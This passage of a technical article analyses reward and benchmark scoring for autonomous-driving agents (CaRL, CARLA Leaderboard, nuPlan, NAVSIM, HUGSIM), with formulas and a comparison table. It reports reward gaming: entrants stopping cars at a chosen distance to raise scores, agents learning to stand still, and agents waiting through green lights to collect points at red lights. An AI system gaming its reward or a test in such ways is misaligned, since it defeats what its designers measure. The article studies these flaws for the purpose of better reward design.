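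*CarLLaVA* (2024) also stopped its car after a set distance, but waited until the steering was nearly straight so that the car wouldn't block a junction. *SimLingo* (2025) lists official scores for several stopping distances: 3.93 at 1,300 metres, 4.49 at 1,800, 6.87 at 2,100 and 6.35 at 2,400. The difference between the last two means little, because Zimmerlin and colleagues saw the scores of identical agents differ by more than a point. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that even the best agents scored less than 7 out of 100 on version 2.0. With scores this low, the choice of stopping distance could decide the ranking.

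The CARLA team acknowledged that participants were looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their driving agents, and introduced a new scoring formula in March 2025. If infractions occur at a steady rate, with a total weight of $a$ over the whole route, the score after completing a fraction $x$ of the route is now 100$x$/(1 + $ax$), which always rises with distance.

A car can still score higher by stopping when it detects a hazard ahead. A car that has completed 90 per cent of a route without an infraction scores 90 if it stops. If it finishes the route but hits a vehicle on the way, it scores 59. Under the new formula, each further collision also lowers the score by a smaller percentage. An eleventh collision with a vehicle lowers it by 8 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under the old formula.

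Neither version acts as a reward clamp, because the car can keep raising its score after a collision. The factor also reduces the points the car has already earned, which a clamp does not change. But the score never falls below zero, so staying parked is never the better choice, however often the car crashes.

### CaRL

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, turned this kind of score into a training reward that does include a clamp. At each step the agent receives

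$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step and the factors $p_t$ are 1 unless the car is breaking a minor rule. Collisions, red light violations and other serious infractions end the episode. For collisions and red lights, the car also loses $T$ = 1. This is a clamp at zero plus a small one-off penalty.

The speeding factor reduces the reward gradually, reaching zero at 8 km/h over the limit. Driving on the pavement or on the wrong side of the road reduces the reward to zero. If the car would hit something within one second at current speeds, the program halves the car's reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. Breaking all six comfort limits at once has the same effect.

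These lasting reductions, like the violation flag for a clamp, raise the question of what information the agent needs. Jaeger and colleagues give the value function, but not the policy, the time remaining in a reduction. Without discounting, a policy with this information could gain by waiting 50 seconds for the full reward to return. At their discount factor of 0.99, such a wait would lose far more reward than it saved.

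CaRL's reward fails the first test because a car that crashes halfway along the route gets 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car gets 0. On a 1 km training route, the car gets a point every 10 metres, so it would have to crash once every 10 metres for the penalties to cancel the reward for driving. Jaeger and colleagues keep $T$ small on purpose, so that an untrained agent doesn't lose reward by starting to drive, but this means the clamp has to provide nearly all the deterrence.

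Discounting weakens the clamp. A crash halfway through a route forfeits 50 points, but at γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second the agent gives little weight to rewards more than about ten seconds away. At CaRL's average speed of 16.4 km/h, the discounted value of the lost reward is only about 4.6 points. An extra crash risk of almost 2 per cent is therefore worth taking for a manoeuvre that gains a tenth of a point.

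The trained CaRL agent was still much better than earlier ones. On 36 routes with many staged hazards, it had a driving score of 64 under the Leaderboard 2.0 formula. Roach, an earlier agent with a more complicated reward, scored 22, and Think2Drive scored 7. CaRL hit another vehicle 0.36 times per kilometre and Roach 2.42 times. CaRL also trained on about 30 times as much data, so the improvement isn't due to the reward alone.

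A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the reward. With small batches of training data, agents scored 34 with Roach's reward and 21 with CaRL's. With batches four times as large, the score with Roach's reward fell to 2 and the score with CaRL's rose to 38. Roach's reward includes points for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Some agents therefore learned to wait through green lights to collect points at the next red.

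CaRL's training also shows that simulated runs can be far too short to test for rare crashes. Its 300 million steps equal about 8,300 hours of driving, or roughly 137,000 km at its final average speed. An agent that crashed once per million kilometres would probably finish such a run without crashing, in which case the size of the crash penalty would not affect what it learned.

### When the route ends before the episode

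Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL on nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. Each nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route earlier. Once a car had finished, it had no more reward to lose, so ending the episode did not deter it, and the agents drove aggressively to make quick progress. For the same reason, clamping the reward at zero fails to deter an agent from running a red light late in an episode.

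The researchers solved this with a reward for every step without a serious infraction:

$$r^*_t = (1-s)\,r_t + \frac{100\,s}{N}.$$

With $s$ = 0.6 and $N$ = 150 steps, the car earns 0.4 points per step for continuing. If it crashes with 50 steps left, it now loses 20 points, even if it has completed the route. The total still can't exceed 100, so the car can't collect unlimited reward by staying safe and going nowhere.

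### Scores that drop to zero

NAVSIM, another benchmark based on recorded traffic, scores a car's planned path through a short scene. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives the formula for the first version as

$$NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}.$$

$NC$ stands for no at-fault collision and $DAC$ for staying within the drivable area. The other terms measure time to collision, progress and comfort. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), $NC$ is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. The car is at fault if it hits something with its front, hits a stopped object, or is struck from the side while it occupies several lanes or has left the road. $DAC$ is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area at any time.

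This score passes the first test. A car that stands still makes no progress but scores 7/12, or 58 per cent, if it gets full marks for time to collision and comfort, while a car that hits another road user scores 0.

NAVSIM's score does less well on the second test. A perfect drive scores 1, so driving and standing still have the same expected score when the probability of a crash, $p$, is 7/12. A plan with a 40 per cent chance of a crash and otherwise perfect marks has an expected score of 0.6, which is higher than the 5/12 for standing still. NAVSIM was designed to rank planners, but anyone who uses its score as a training reward also adopts this risk tolerance.

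The second version, NAVSIM-v2, also sets the score to 0 for running a red light or driving in the wrong direction. *PlanWAM* describes an exception that gives the car full marks for a check if the recorded human driver failed it. This avoids penalising the car for errors in the data. Jaeger and colleagues found that drivers in nuPlan's recordings regularly seem to run red lights, partly because the labels are wrong. But the exception also excuses a car that copies a human driver's real mistake.

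nuPlan's own score is 0 after an at-fault collision too, but it has an additional check for cars that make no progress. If a parked car fails this check, it ties with a crash, and any chance of success then makes driving worthwhile. HUGSIM, a third simulator, is more lenient. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that a collision there sets only the score for that step to zero. HUGSIM then averages the steps and multiplies the result by the share of the route completed.

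The table shows the results of the first test for all these scores, assuming that the car drives perfectly until it hits another vehicle halfway and that the run ends there.

| Reward or score | Crash halfway | Parked | Does a collision act as a clamp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (CARLA version) | 49 | 0 | Yes, at zero, with an extra penalty of 1 |
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 | 30 | 0 | No, later progress still counts |
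| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | 29 | 0 | No, later progress still counts |
| HUGSIM | Just under 50 | 0 | No, only one step scores zero |
| nuPlan | 0 | 0 | It goes further and cancels earlier points |
| NAVSIM | 0 | 58 | It goes further and cancels earlier points |

### Training on a score that drops to zero

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trains driving agents on NAVSIM-v2's score with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same scene. The paper reports that using the score directly as the reward can make learning signals sparse and training unstable. If every attempt in a group breaks a serious rule, all of them score 0 and the agent learns nothing from the scene. It also can't learn to cause less harm, because a plan that puts one corner of the car off the road scores the same as one that hits a pedestrian. The paper's method instead treats the safety rules as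 separate constraints.

The part of the score that remains when no rule is broken can also cause problems. To raise CaRL's nuPlan score, Jaeger and colleagues trained a version whose reward adds up progress, time to collision, speed and comfort using the benchmark's weights. With twice as much training data, the score rose from 91.3 to 93.9 in recorded traffic and from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car.

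In preliminary experiments on CARLA, the same kind of reward made the agent worse. A car that stands still gets the full reward for everything except progress, and the agent learned to stand still. This was less of a problem on nuPlan because each run starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, and stopping in recorded traffic can cause a collision. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the additive reward only for getting the best nuPlan score.
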